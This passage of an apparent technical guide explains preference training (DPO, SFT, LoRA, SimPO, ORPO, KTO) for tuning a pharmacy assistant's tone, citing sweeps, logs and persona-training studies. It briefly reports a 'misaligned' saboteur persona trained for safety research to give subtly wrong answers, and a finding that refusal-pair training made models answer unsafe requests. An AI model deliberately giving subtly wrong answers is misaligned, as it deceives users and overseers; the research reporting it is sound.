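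OpenAI used 80% of its 500 pairs for training, 10% for checks during training and 10% for the final test. Its code splits the pairs in the order the questions were generated, without shuffling, so nearly all of the 50 test questions are variations on the last of the ten starting questions, which is about faster shipping. A good score on them is weak evidence of how the model handles complaints or refunds. The pharmacy should hold back a few whole situations for testing, along with some new questions from each of the others. The test prompts need to resemble what customers really ask, so the pharmacy should not balance them as it did the training pairs.

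## Setting up and monitoring the training run

Suppose the pharmacy has 800 triples for training and about 100 more for checks during the run. Its staff must pick a starting model and a few settings, read the training log, and decide which saved version of the model to keep.

### SFT first

Most recipes start with SFT on some of the chosen replies. Preference training in effect multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a warm reply that the starting model almost never writes can stay rare even when its probability is multiplied many times over. SFT makes such replies reasonably likely before DPO starts. Together AI, a company that hosts training jobs, recommends this order when the data is unlike the model's pre-training text.

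The SFT should probably be light. If the model has memorised the chosen replies, their probabilities can hardly rise, so DPO can widen the margin only by lowering the probabilities of the rejected replies.

The frozen SFT model becomes the reference model. Loading the original model by mistake makes the loss keep the assistant close to its old voice. The mistake is visible in the first logged loss, which should be 0.693. With the wrong reference, a run with a beta of 0.1 would start at 0.474 if SFT had raised the chosen log-ratio to 6 and the rejected one to 1.

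### Full training or an adapter

Full training changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ scales the adapter's effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many.

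The memory saving is larger for DPO than for SFT because the policy and the reference model can share the frozen weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the shared weights take about 16 GB, compared with 144 GB for full training with a separate reference model. If the SFT stage also produced an adapter, the software keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared full DPO training with DPO training of an adapter, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a test of school mathematics. The model scored 14.4% with full training and 16.0% with an adapter, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for tone, but an adapter is the obvious choice for a small organisation.

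A small adapter can change a model drastically. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained 0.034% of the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, using a compressed 4-bit copy of its weights to save memory. By the end of training, the average token in a rejected reply was about a million times less likely than at the start. On the uncompressed model, the same adapter produced a margin of about 3 instead of 7, which corresponds to a factor of only about 400. The pharmacy should therefore test the model in the numerical format that its customers will use.

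### Learning rate, beta and batch size

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. The batch size is the number of triples in each update, and an epoch is one pass through the data. Xu, Turki and colleagues, the Apertus 1.5 team, published unusually thorough sweeps of these settings using full training. The last column shows the change in average benchmark score from the SFT model.

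| Method and starting model | Settings tried | Best setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard offline DPO, Apertus 1.0 8B | Learning rate $5\times10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$; beta 0.01 to 1; batch 128 to 512 | $5\times10^{-7}$; beta 0.05; batch 512 | +4.1 |
| Length-normalised offline DPO, same model | Learning rate $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$; beta 0.5 to 100; batch 128 | $10^{-6}$; beta 25 | +5.5 |
| Online DPO, early Apertus 1.5 8B | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$; beta 0.1; 256 prompts per update | $5\times10^{-6}$ | +4.4 |
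| Offline, then online DPO, same model | Learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for the online part | $5\times10^{-6}$ | +5.4 |
| Online DPO, Apertus 1.0 70B | $5\times10^{-6}$ with beta 0.1; $2\times10^{-6}$ with beta 0.25 or 0.35 | $2\times10^{-6}$; beta 0.25 | +2.8 |

Standard DPO worked about equally well with a range of settings. The ten best of its 60 runs scored within half a point of one another and included all three batch sizes. Nine of them used one of the two highest learning rates, and none used a beta of 0.5 or more.

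The second row divides each log-ratio by the reply's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

In standard DPO, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same small change in each token's log-probability moves the margin more when the reply is long. Dividing by length removes this effect but also changes the scale of beta. For a reply of 250 tokens, a beta of 25 with length division has the same effect as 0.1 in the standard loss. The pharmacy's replies have about 60 tokens, so the equivalent beta would be about 6.

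A high beta also allowed a higher learning rate. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a beta of 25 raised the average by 5.5 points, while betas of 0.5, 2.5 and 5 gave no improvement. The best gain fell to 4.4 points at a beta of 50 and 3.2 at 100.

The average of 16 tests is a questionable guide for a pharmacy. In the best standard run, half of the improvement in the average came from AlpacaEval, the chat test, which rose from 5.1 to 37.7. ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 78.5 to 64.4 in the same run, but only to 73.2 in the best length-normalised run.

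Training the 70B model with the online settings that worked best for the 8B model cut its average reply length from 280 tokens to 160 and its coding score from 60.5 to 44.3, yet its overall average score rose by 1.3 points. Lowering the learning rate and raising beta avoided the damage. The final 70B run used a learning rate of $2.5\times10^{-6}$ and a beta of 0.1, but it started from a model that had already been through offline DPO.

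The team reports that, because of a programming error, the starting model rather than the current policy wrote the replies in the online sweep for the 8B model. They kept the chosen learning rate after fixing the error. They also tried adding 256 offline pairs to each online update. This raised an early checkpoint's average on held-out tests from 52.0 to 53.8, but on the final checkpoints online DPO alone did just as well.

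Other researchers search in similar ranges. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried DPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with betas between 0.01 and 0.3 and learning rates between $3\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. Researchers agree less on the learning rate for adapters. Li used $10^{-6}$, and Yuan used $5\times10^{-5}$.

None of these sweeps trained on a few hundred triples about tone, so the pharmacy can't just copy their settings. The offline Apertus run made about 1,900 updates in one epoch at a batch size of 128. With 800 triples, the same batch size gives six updates per epoch, while a batch size of 32 gives 25. A sensible first attempt would be an adapter of rank 16, a beta of 0.1, a batch size of 32 and two epochs, repeated at learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$. Each run takes little time, and the staff can compare the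 replies side by side.

### Reading the training log

The software should log the loss, margin, pair accuracy, chosen log-probability and rejected log-probability on both the training triples and the checking set. Pair accuracy is the share of triples with a positive margin. Many tools multiply the log-ratios by beta and report the results as "rewards".

In this invented log from the checking set, beta is 0.1 and all the triples behave alike:

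| Updates | Loss | Margin | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.513 | 0.4 | +1 | −3 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 1.0 | +1.5 | −8.5 |
| 40 | 0.127 | 2.0 | −2 | −22 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 3.0 | −9 | −39 |

The loss and the margin improve throughout, and pair accuracy reaches 100% at the first measurement. Only the fourth column shows that something changed after update 20. By the end, a chosen reply is about 8,000 times less likely than it was at the start. For a 60-token reply, each token is about 14% less likely on average, which may or may not be harmless.

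In real training runs, the margin between the chosen and rejected rewards often grows mainly because the rejected reward falls. *ACPO* (2026) trained a model that handles images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the chosen reward rose briefly and then declined to about 2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. Almost all of the resulting margin of 27 came from suppressing the rejected replies.

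If the checking loss rises while the training loss falls, the model is memorising its triples. Together AI can stop a run automatically when the checking loss stops improving, which saves money, but this would not have stopped the run in the invented log. It is safer to save the model every ten updates, have each saved version answer the same 50 prompts, and read the answers. These prompts should not come from the final test, because the staff use them to choose a version.

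### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named likelihood displacement, in which the chosen replies lose probability, and examined where that probability goes. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to replies about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used one training example with single-token answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and the word that gained was often "Yes". Across three models and several pairs of words, the preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. Displacement therefore occurred without long replies or conflicts between training examples, and in some models without SFT, although earlier work had proposed all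 three as causes.

The mechanism lies in how a model represents words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the vector $h$, and has another vector, $W_z$, for each token $z$. The token's score is the product $W_z \cdot h$, and higher scores become higher probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities is therefore

$$\log\pi(\text{No}) - \log\pi(\text{Never}) = (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})\cdot h$$

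The quickest way to increase the score of "No" relative to "Never" is to move $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. This also changes the score of every other token whose vector is not orthogonal to that direction.

An invented example shows how "Yes" can gain the most probability. The first number in each word's vector represents how affirmative the word is, and the second represents how ordinary it is. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1), which points towards less negative and more ordinary words.

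| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the triple required. But what the two words share, their negative meaning, mostly cancels out when one vector is subtracted from the other. What remains points towards "Yes". (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which the full analysis includes.)

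In longer replies, a second effect concentrates probability on the tokens the model already favoured. After the two replies diverge, the rejected reply's tokens follow text that the chosen reply doesn't contain, so nothing directly offsets the training that lowers their probability. Lowering one token's probability raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If two alternatives have probabilities of 70% and 25%, the first one's score rises nearly three times as much. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed this effect, which it calls squeezing, in a small model trained on Anthropic's conversations.

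### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge identified the refusals. If only one reply was a refusal, it was preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. Since both models already refused often, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

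DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. No triple in the training data had an answer chosen over a refusal. But triples with two refusals taught the models to favour one refusal over the other, and probability moved to harmful answers, much as it had moved to "Yes". Training only on triples with two harmful answers had the same effect.

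A pharmacy that wants its assistant to refuse kindly might well train it on pairs of refusals, one kind and one curt. With enough of these pairs and nothing else, the assistant could become kinder but also start answering questions it should refuse.

To find the risky triples in advance, the researchers derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's vectors $h$ over all positions in the chosen reply, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected reply:

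$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected reply's probability also lowers the chosen reply's, and the second estimates how much raising the chosen reply directly offsets this. A higher score means a greater risk that the chosen reply becomes less likely. If $H_w$ is (4, 0), a rejected reply with $H_l$ of (0, 4) gives −16, and a very similar reply with (4, 1) gives 0. A similar reply of twice the length, with (8, 2), gives +16, so the score partly depends on length. The researchers filtered with a version that corrects for this.

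Models were trained on groups of 512 triples from a general preference dataset, with CHES scores that differed between groups. The probability of the chosen replies fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the fall. The pharmacy therefore need not discard its edited pairs just because their wording is nearly identical, but their CHES scores would be a useful check.

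### Remedies and later evidence

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of triples with the lowest length-corrected scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Filtering this way would leave a pharmacy that has 800 triples with only 40 to 120, so it would do better to write more pairs that contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer.

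Such severe filtering doesn't suit every purpose. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied the CHES score to general chat data and got a win rate of 13.9% when it kept 90% of the triples and 11.9% when it kept half. Computing the scores took 50 minutes on eight high-end processors.

Filtering by a judge's scores takes less work. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) drops safety pairs if the two replies are about equally safe or the chosen reply is unsafe. This would remove most pairs in which both replies are refusals.

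*An added likelihood term.* The second remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The DPO loss was the same for the two later states of the ibuprofen triple, in which the chosen reply had log-probabilities of −40 and −45. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 60 tokens, the new term adds 0.333 in the first state and 0.375 in the second, so the total loss is now lower in the first. The difference is small compared with a DPO loss of 0.263, and a larger $\lambda$ would widen it. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

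Yuan's experiment, from November 2026, shows that training can damage a model's skills even when the chosen curve stays steady. It combined length-normalised DPO with this term at $\lambda = 0.5$. The chosen replies' probability hardly moved, and at least 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected replies. Yuan then tested three skills with eight repeated runs. Accuracy fell by a negligible 0.55 points at extracting details from company filings, by 3.5 points at writing commands for other software, and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories with only a label as the answer.

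Most of the triples had rewarded long analytical replies, which may have made the bare label harder to produce. Yuan did not test that explanation or run the training without the added term for comparison. Most of the damage occurred while the margin was between 1 and 3, a range that an ordinary run can easily reach. If the pharmacy uses the same model to sort incoming messages, it should check after every run that the model still sorts them correctly, even though none of the triples involve sorting.

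The third remedy is to use on-policy pairs, which are built from the model's own samples. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers paired the best and worst of several samples from each SFT model. They kept a pair only if the judge scored the best reply high enough and the gap between the two scores was wide enough. For safety prompts, scored on a five-point scale, this meant a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1.

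Online DPO samples from the model repeatedly during training, which gives it a way to correct displacement. If training moves probability to harmful answers, those answers appear in the next batch, where a judge can reject them if it recognises the harm. A fixed dataset lacks this correction, even when its answers come from the model. Razin and colleagues used such samples but drew them only once, before training, which was not enough to prevent displacement.

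Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute it to similar replies but measure similarity differently. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to interference between triples. Making one reply more likely also makes replies with similar meanings more likely, so making a rejected reply less likely in one triple can do the same to a similar chosen reply in another. This suggests that the pharmacy should look for contradictions across its whole dataset as well as within each pair.

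### Other losses

Three well-known variants change more than the scale of the margin. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) addresses a weakness of DPO, which can count a triple as correct while the rejected reply is still the more likely one. It drops the reference model and compares the two replies' average log-probabilities per token. If $a(y)$ is this average for a reply $y$, and $\gamma$ is a required gap, the loss is

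$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

In the ibuprofen triple, the chosen reply starts with a log-probability of −42 over about 60 tokens, or −0.7 per token, and the disclaimer starts at −38 over about 20, or −1.9 per token. SimPO compares these per-token averages, so the chosen reply starts ahead. SimPO saves memory, but its loss doesn't keep the model near its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of the run have to limit how far it moves.

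ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) removes the separate SFT stage. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w|x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{o(y_w|x)}{o(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, which raises the probability of the chosen reply throughout training, much as the added likelihood term does in DPO. In the second term, $o = p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a reply. Implementations usually take $p$ as a per-token average because the probability of a whole reply is almost zero.

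KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) is for replies that don't come in pairs. If customers have marked single replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the pharmacy has no triples, but it can use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a good reply} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho(y))\big)\big] & \text{for a bad one} \end{cases}$$

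Here $z_0$ estimates the policy's average drift from the reference model, so a good reply's log-probability has to rise by more than that average. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct an imbalance between the numbers of good and bad replies. With 900 good replies and 100 bad ones, a $\lambda_U$ nine times as large as $\lambda_D$ makes the two groups count equally. KTO can't correct biased ratings, and customers may rate flattering replies too highly.

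Controlled comparisons give little reason to start with a variant of DPO. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 20 losses, five times each. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than standard DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO. On general tests unrelated to the training, the methods differed by less than a point at either model size.

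SimPO's poor result may be partly due to its settings. Li lists a beta of 0.1 for the experiments, while *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tried values from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO. Five runs per loss would also be too few to detect modest improvements. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction. These results concern mathematics, so for tone they mainly suggest that the pharmacy should work on the triples first.

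### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First loss is far from 0.693 | The reference model is not the starting model | Load the SFT model or SFT adapter as the reference |
| Loss stays near 0.69 | Learning rate too low, too few updates, or contradictory labels | Check for swapped replies, then raise the learning rate |
| Pair accuracy nears 100% within a few updates | Length or another accidental trait predicts the label | Repeat the audit and rewrite the pairs |
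| Training loss falls while checking loss rises | Memorised triples | Keep an earlier version, use fewer epochs or add more situations |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fall steeply | Likelihood displacement | Read samples, add the likelihood term, replace pairs of very similar replies |
| Chosen curve is flat but unrelated skills get worse | Heavy suppression of rejected replies | Stop at a smaller margin and add examples of the lost skill |
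| Replies become much shorter | Learning rate too high, or short chosen replies | Lower the learning rate, raise beta, match lengths |
| Refusal training produces more unsafe answers | Too many pairs of two refusals | Pair refusals with unsafe answers |
| Repeated words or fragments | Too strong a push against rejected replies | Return to an earlier version and lower the learning rate |

### Where to run it in December 2026

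OpenAI's fine-tuning platform is no longer a practical choice for a new project. OpenAI closed it on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, but OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions on 14 January.

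Microsoft's Foundry service has offered DPO for the GPT-4.1 family since June 2025 (AliciaFrame, 2025, *June Fine-Tuning Updates*). Microsoft's *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* uses GPT-4.1 mini to correct an assistant's tone. According to a Microsoft notice (2026), customers can train GPT-4.1 models until the base model retires, then use the fine-tuned models for another year. The notice also set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for becoming a fine-tuning customer of the models it covers, so newcomers should confirm access before preparing files.

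Amazon's SageMaker supports DPO with adapters or full training. AWS's *DPO* lists learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$, batch sizes from 16 to 128 and adapter ranks from 8 to 128. It limits beta to 0.001 to 0.1 and names it `adam_beta`, which is easy to confuse with an Adam optimiser setting. Together AI also hosts DPO and reports pair accuracy, divergence from the reference model and the log-probabilities of both replies.

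The pharmacy can also run everything itself with an open-weight model and free software such as TRL or OpenRLHF. This takes more technical skill, but the pharmacy keeps the model, can compute CHES scores and can use any of the losses above. With an adapter, an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single large graphics processor, which the pharmacy can rent by the hour.

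## Tuning voice and tone

### A trail guide that talks down to hikers

Microsoft's trail guide notebook, an exercise for programmers, shows how small a tone-tuning job can be. A fictional hiking company's assistant gives sound information but is dismissive when people ask about dangerous routes. Microsoft supplies 275 triples to correct this tone in GPT-4.1 mini, each containing a prompt, a respectful chosen reply and a condescending rejected one.

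Before training, 38% of the model's replies to 50 prompts had an acceptable tone, compared with 72% for the larger GPT-4.1. Learners choose the number of epochs, batch size and learning rate themselves, so there is no standard score for the tuned model to compare with the 38%. Microsoft specifies the settings for an optional second run on new triples, which might cover winter hiking. That run uses two epochs, a batch size of 1 and half the default learning rate to avoid undoing the first run's training.

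A test of 50 replies can detect only a large change. A pass rate of 38% means that 19 replies passed, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 52%. A tuned model that scored 50% might therefore be no better, though one that scored 80% almost certainly would be. Even then, the model might only have memorised its examples, because the code takes the test prompts from the first 50 lines of the training file, although the notebook describes them as held out. The code also judges coherence, fluency and groundedness but not tone, so a pharmacy that copied it would have to add a tone judge.

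A subtler fault in the sample triple is that its two replies differ in advice as well as tone, although Microsoft describes the assistant's knowledge as correct and only its tone as wrong. A hiker of moderate ability asks whether a ridge called Knife's Edge is suitable. The chosen reply calls it achievable with the right preparation and suggests a guided day trip, while the rejected reply tells the hiker to stick to easier trails for several years. From 275 such triples, the model could learn to encourage hikers to attempt difficult routes as well as to be polite. To teach tone alone, the rejected reply should also call the ridge achievable with preparation, but in a rude tone.

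### Eleven personas from written constitutions

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO on a much larger scale to change an assistant's whole manner. They trained three chat models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas. Eight are mostly matters of style: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three also involve values. The "flourishing" persona is candid and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one is a saboteur made for safety research.

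Each persona starts from a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that the researchers wrote by hand. One line for the humorous persona reads "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers revised the wording after testing early models.

They then built the triples, using a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, as the teacher to write the chosen replies. Its system prompt contained the constitution and an instruction to express the traits without mentioning them. The student, the model in training, answered the same prompts without any such instruction, and its replies became the rejected ones. As with OpenAI's Good Vibes pairs, the saved triples leave out the instructions. Some prompts came from a general dataset. Others were written to bring out particular lines of the constitution, and these made the training much more efficient.

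The DPO run used adapters of rank 64, a batch size of 32 and a beta of 0.1. The paper prints the learning rate as $5^{-5}$, which presumably means $5\times10^{-5}$. To stabilise training, the loss also included a per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model and the added likelihood term, which had a weight of 0.1. Each run had about 6 million tokens of training data, roughly fifty times as much as the pharmacy's 800 short triples would contain.

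A second stage used SFT on text that the DPO-trained model wrote about itself. The model wrote 1,000 answers to each of ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama model expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues hoped this material would teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

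### What the personas changed

To find out which traits a model favours, the researchers told it to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing its choice. A judge read the reply and guessed which trait the model had chosen. The guesses from 25,000 replies gave each of about 150 traits an Elo score, which rises whenever the judge picks that trait over another. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after both stages of training on the loving constitution, where 1 would mean an identical order. Traits such as arrogance fell in the rankings, even though the constitutions mainly describe wanted behaviour.

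Another test added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts. A classifier trained to tell the 11 personas apart then checked whether the replies still showed the right one. The fine-tuned models kept their personas best on average, and training with both stages worked better than DPO alone. However, a pharmacy may not want its model to resist all of these instructions. One of the eight politely asks for a neutral, natural tone, and the model should adopt that tone when a customer asks for it.

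The clearest comparison of the two stages comes from a test in which the original, untrained model answers first, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. The first answer is in the old assistant's manner, which makes the trained model more likely to revert to that manner. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, and a judge's verdicts on coherence.

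| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-turn score, DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second-turn score, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Both stages judged more coherent than DPO alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Both stages judged more coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Both stages judged more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

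DPO alone therefore produced personas that usually lasted into the second turn, and the second stage made them steadier. The rise in correlation to 0.87 and the better results than system prompts and steering came from both stages combined, so they aren't evidence for DPO on its own.

The second stage's advantage may come from its multi-turn format or the extra training rather than from self-reflection. The test concerns a second turn, and the second stage included ten-turn conversations, while the DPO triples contained only single exchanges. The second stage also added about 8 million tokens of training. A fair control would train on the same number of tokens of ordinary multi-turn conversations in the teacher's voice. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the mechanism and suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the material.

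They also warn that the results may be circular because GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the chosen replies and judged the traits and coherence. It may have given higher scores to models that had learned its patterns. They recommend using human raters and a second judge. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, only the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for subtly wrong answers, scored notably lower. Its Llama version fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the loving version scored 65.3%, a drop within the margin of error.

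### How much DPO adds to SFT

The pharmacy will probably run SFT first, so it needs to know what DPO adds. Two studies from 2026 help isolate that effect, although both concern fictional characters.

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the style of eight characters. The model writes a short plan before each rewrite. After SFT, Zhu made the rejected replies by removing the character's typical words from the prompt and running the SFT model again, which gave accurate but bland sentences. Zhu also discarded pairs whose two replies differed too much in length.

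| Training | Meaning kept | Style | Style, counting only rewrites that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
| SFT, then standard DPO | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| SFT, then DPO with the same plan in both replies | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |

Standard DPO strengthened the style but lost enough meaning to cancel the gain. It also ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, which Zhu takes as a sign that the model was distinguishing the replies by their plans. Copying the chosen reply's plan into the rejected reply removed that shortcut, because the identical plans cancelled out of the margin and left only the finished sentence for DPO to train on.

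The remaining gain is small, and results on other measures are mixed. A language model rated the characters' consistency at 2.79 out of 5 after SFT and 3.14 after the better DPO run, but it gave 3.80 to a simpler SFT model that wrote no plans. Human raters found the DPO model slightly more natural than that simpler model (2.83 against 2.60). They didn't rate the SFT model from just before DPO, so their scores don't show what DPO contributed.

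In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to play characters whose outlook changes during a novel. Harry Potter, for example, should favour punishment early in the series and forgiveness later. They put the same question to a character at several points in the story and wrote a reference reply for each. They then used SFT to train the model to imitate the reply that fits a given point, and DPO to train it to prefer that reply to one the same character might have given at another point.

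The 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 out of 100 before training, 57.3 after SFT and 60.2 after DPO. Another tally in the paper gives 58.4 for SFT, so DPO added two or three points. DPO's gains came in situations that the novels don't contain, while SFT alone did better on scenes taken directly from the books.

Song and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a judge's rubric score as the reward, and the total score rose to 68.2. The gain in the qualities that the rubric rewarded held up with three different judges. Ratings of how convincingly the character developed over the story rose with one judge and fell with the other two. The reward had covered only one point in the story at a time.

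This way of building triples suits tone well. A character has a constant manner and a state that changes with events, much as an assistant has a voice and a tone. When both replies are in character, DPO can train mainly on whether a reply fits the moment. In one example, both of Don Quixote's replies keep his chivalrous language, but only the chosen one is softened by his repentance.

### Using a system prompt or steering instead

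A system prompt needs no training, and staff can change it in a minute. It can also produce a strong persona. The teacher model that wrote the chosen replies for Maiya and colleagues got its persona from a prompt alone. Training then transferred its manner to smaller models, which kept it without the instructions.

Prompted personas were the most likely to collapse when users told the model to stop role-playing. Coherence depended on the model. Gemma's fully trained versions beat its prompted ones in 56.5% of comparisons (standard error 6.2 points), which is close to a draw. A pharmacy should therefore try a good prompt first and train only if the model doesn't keep the voice, or if the instructions have become long and costly to process with every message.

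The form of the prompt matters too. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used language models to rewrite users' messages in different styles. A judge preferred the rewrites in 60% of comparisons when the prompt listed separate settings for features such as punctuation, emoji and abbreviations, and in 33% when it described the style in one or two sentences. In a stricter comparison with matched content, the two forms did equally well on style, but the separate settings preserved the user's request more often. Doan and colleagues also drafted 12 response styles for assistants along eight axes, including warmth, density, jargon and certainty. The pharmacy could use such a list in its system prompt and in its instructions to a model that writes chosen replies.

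Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it generates text. At each layer, the model represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. Maiya and colleagues collected activations from replies with and without a persona, found the main direction in which they differed, and added a multiple of that direction to the model's activations during generation. The model's parameters don't change, so a developer can switch the effect off at once.

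On Llama and Gemma, steering was fairly resistant to the instructions to drop the persona, but on Qwen it was not. Its strength was hard to set, and the researchers tuned it by hand to multipliers of 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic model produced a stream of capitals and hyphens, while the trained one gave a readable sarcastic answer. Steering also needs access to the model's internals, which a hosted service may not allow.

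Training a model to have a trait may fail even when prompting for it works. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions describing a moderate dislike of risk. A model with this trait should value a coin toss for $100 at about $38, so it should prefer a guaranteed $40 to the toss, but not a guaranteed $5. The researchers tried 12 constitutions on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

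All four models made similar choices when given the constitution as a prompt. The researchers then trained each model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that could see the constitution, much as in the charter stage of Apertus 1.5. The Gemma models came close to their prompted versions, while the Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well short of theirs. Gemma hardly changed over the first two million tokens and then improved sharply, so stopping early would have missed this improvement. Qwen's results improved when the researchers changed the form of the questions, and the best trained version of each Qwen model then outperformed its prompted version.

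DPO appears in this study only as a baseline, trained on 600 pairs that all used the same multiple-choice format. When a question had no options, the DPO models and the SFT baselines often answered in their training format anyway and put the whole budget on the gamble. The pharmacy should expect a similar problem if all its training prompts are one-line questions, because customers also send long complaints and half-finished sentences.

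Dhoot and colleagues also found that statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") were more effective on all four models than rules beginning with "whenever", and that adding worked examples usually made the results worse. These findings concern attitudes to money and may not apply to tone of voice, but they are easy to test on a teacher's prompt. The training also had the unplanned effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer an immediate reward to a larger later one, though the constitutions concerned risk, not patience.

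### Exaggeration, sameness and flattery

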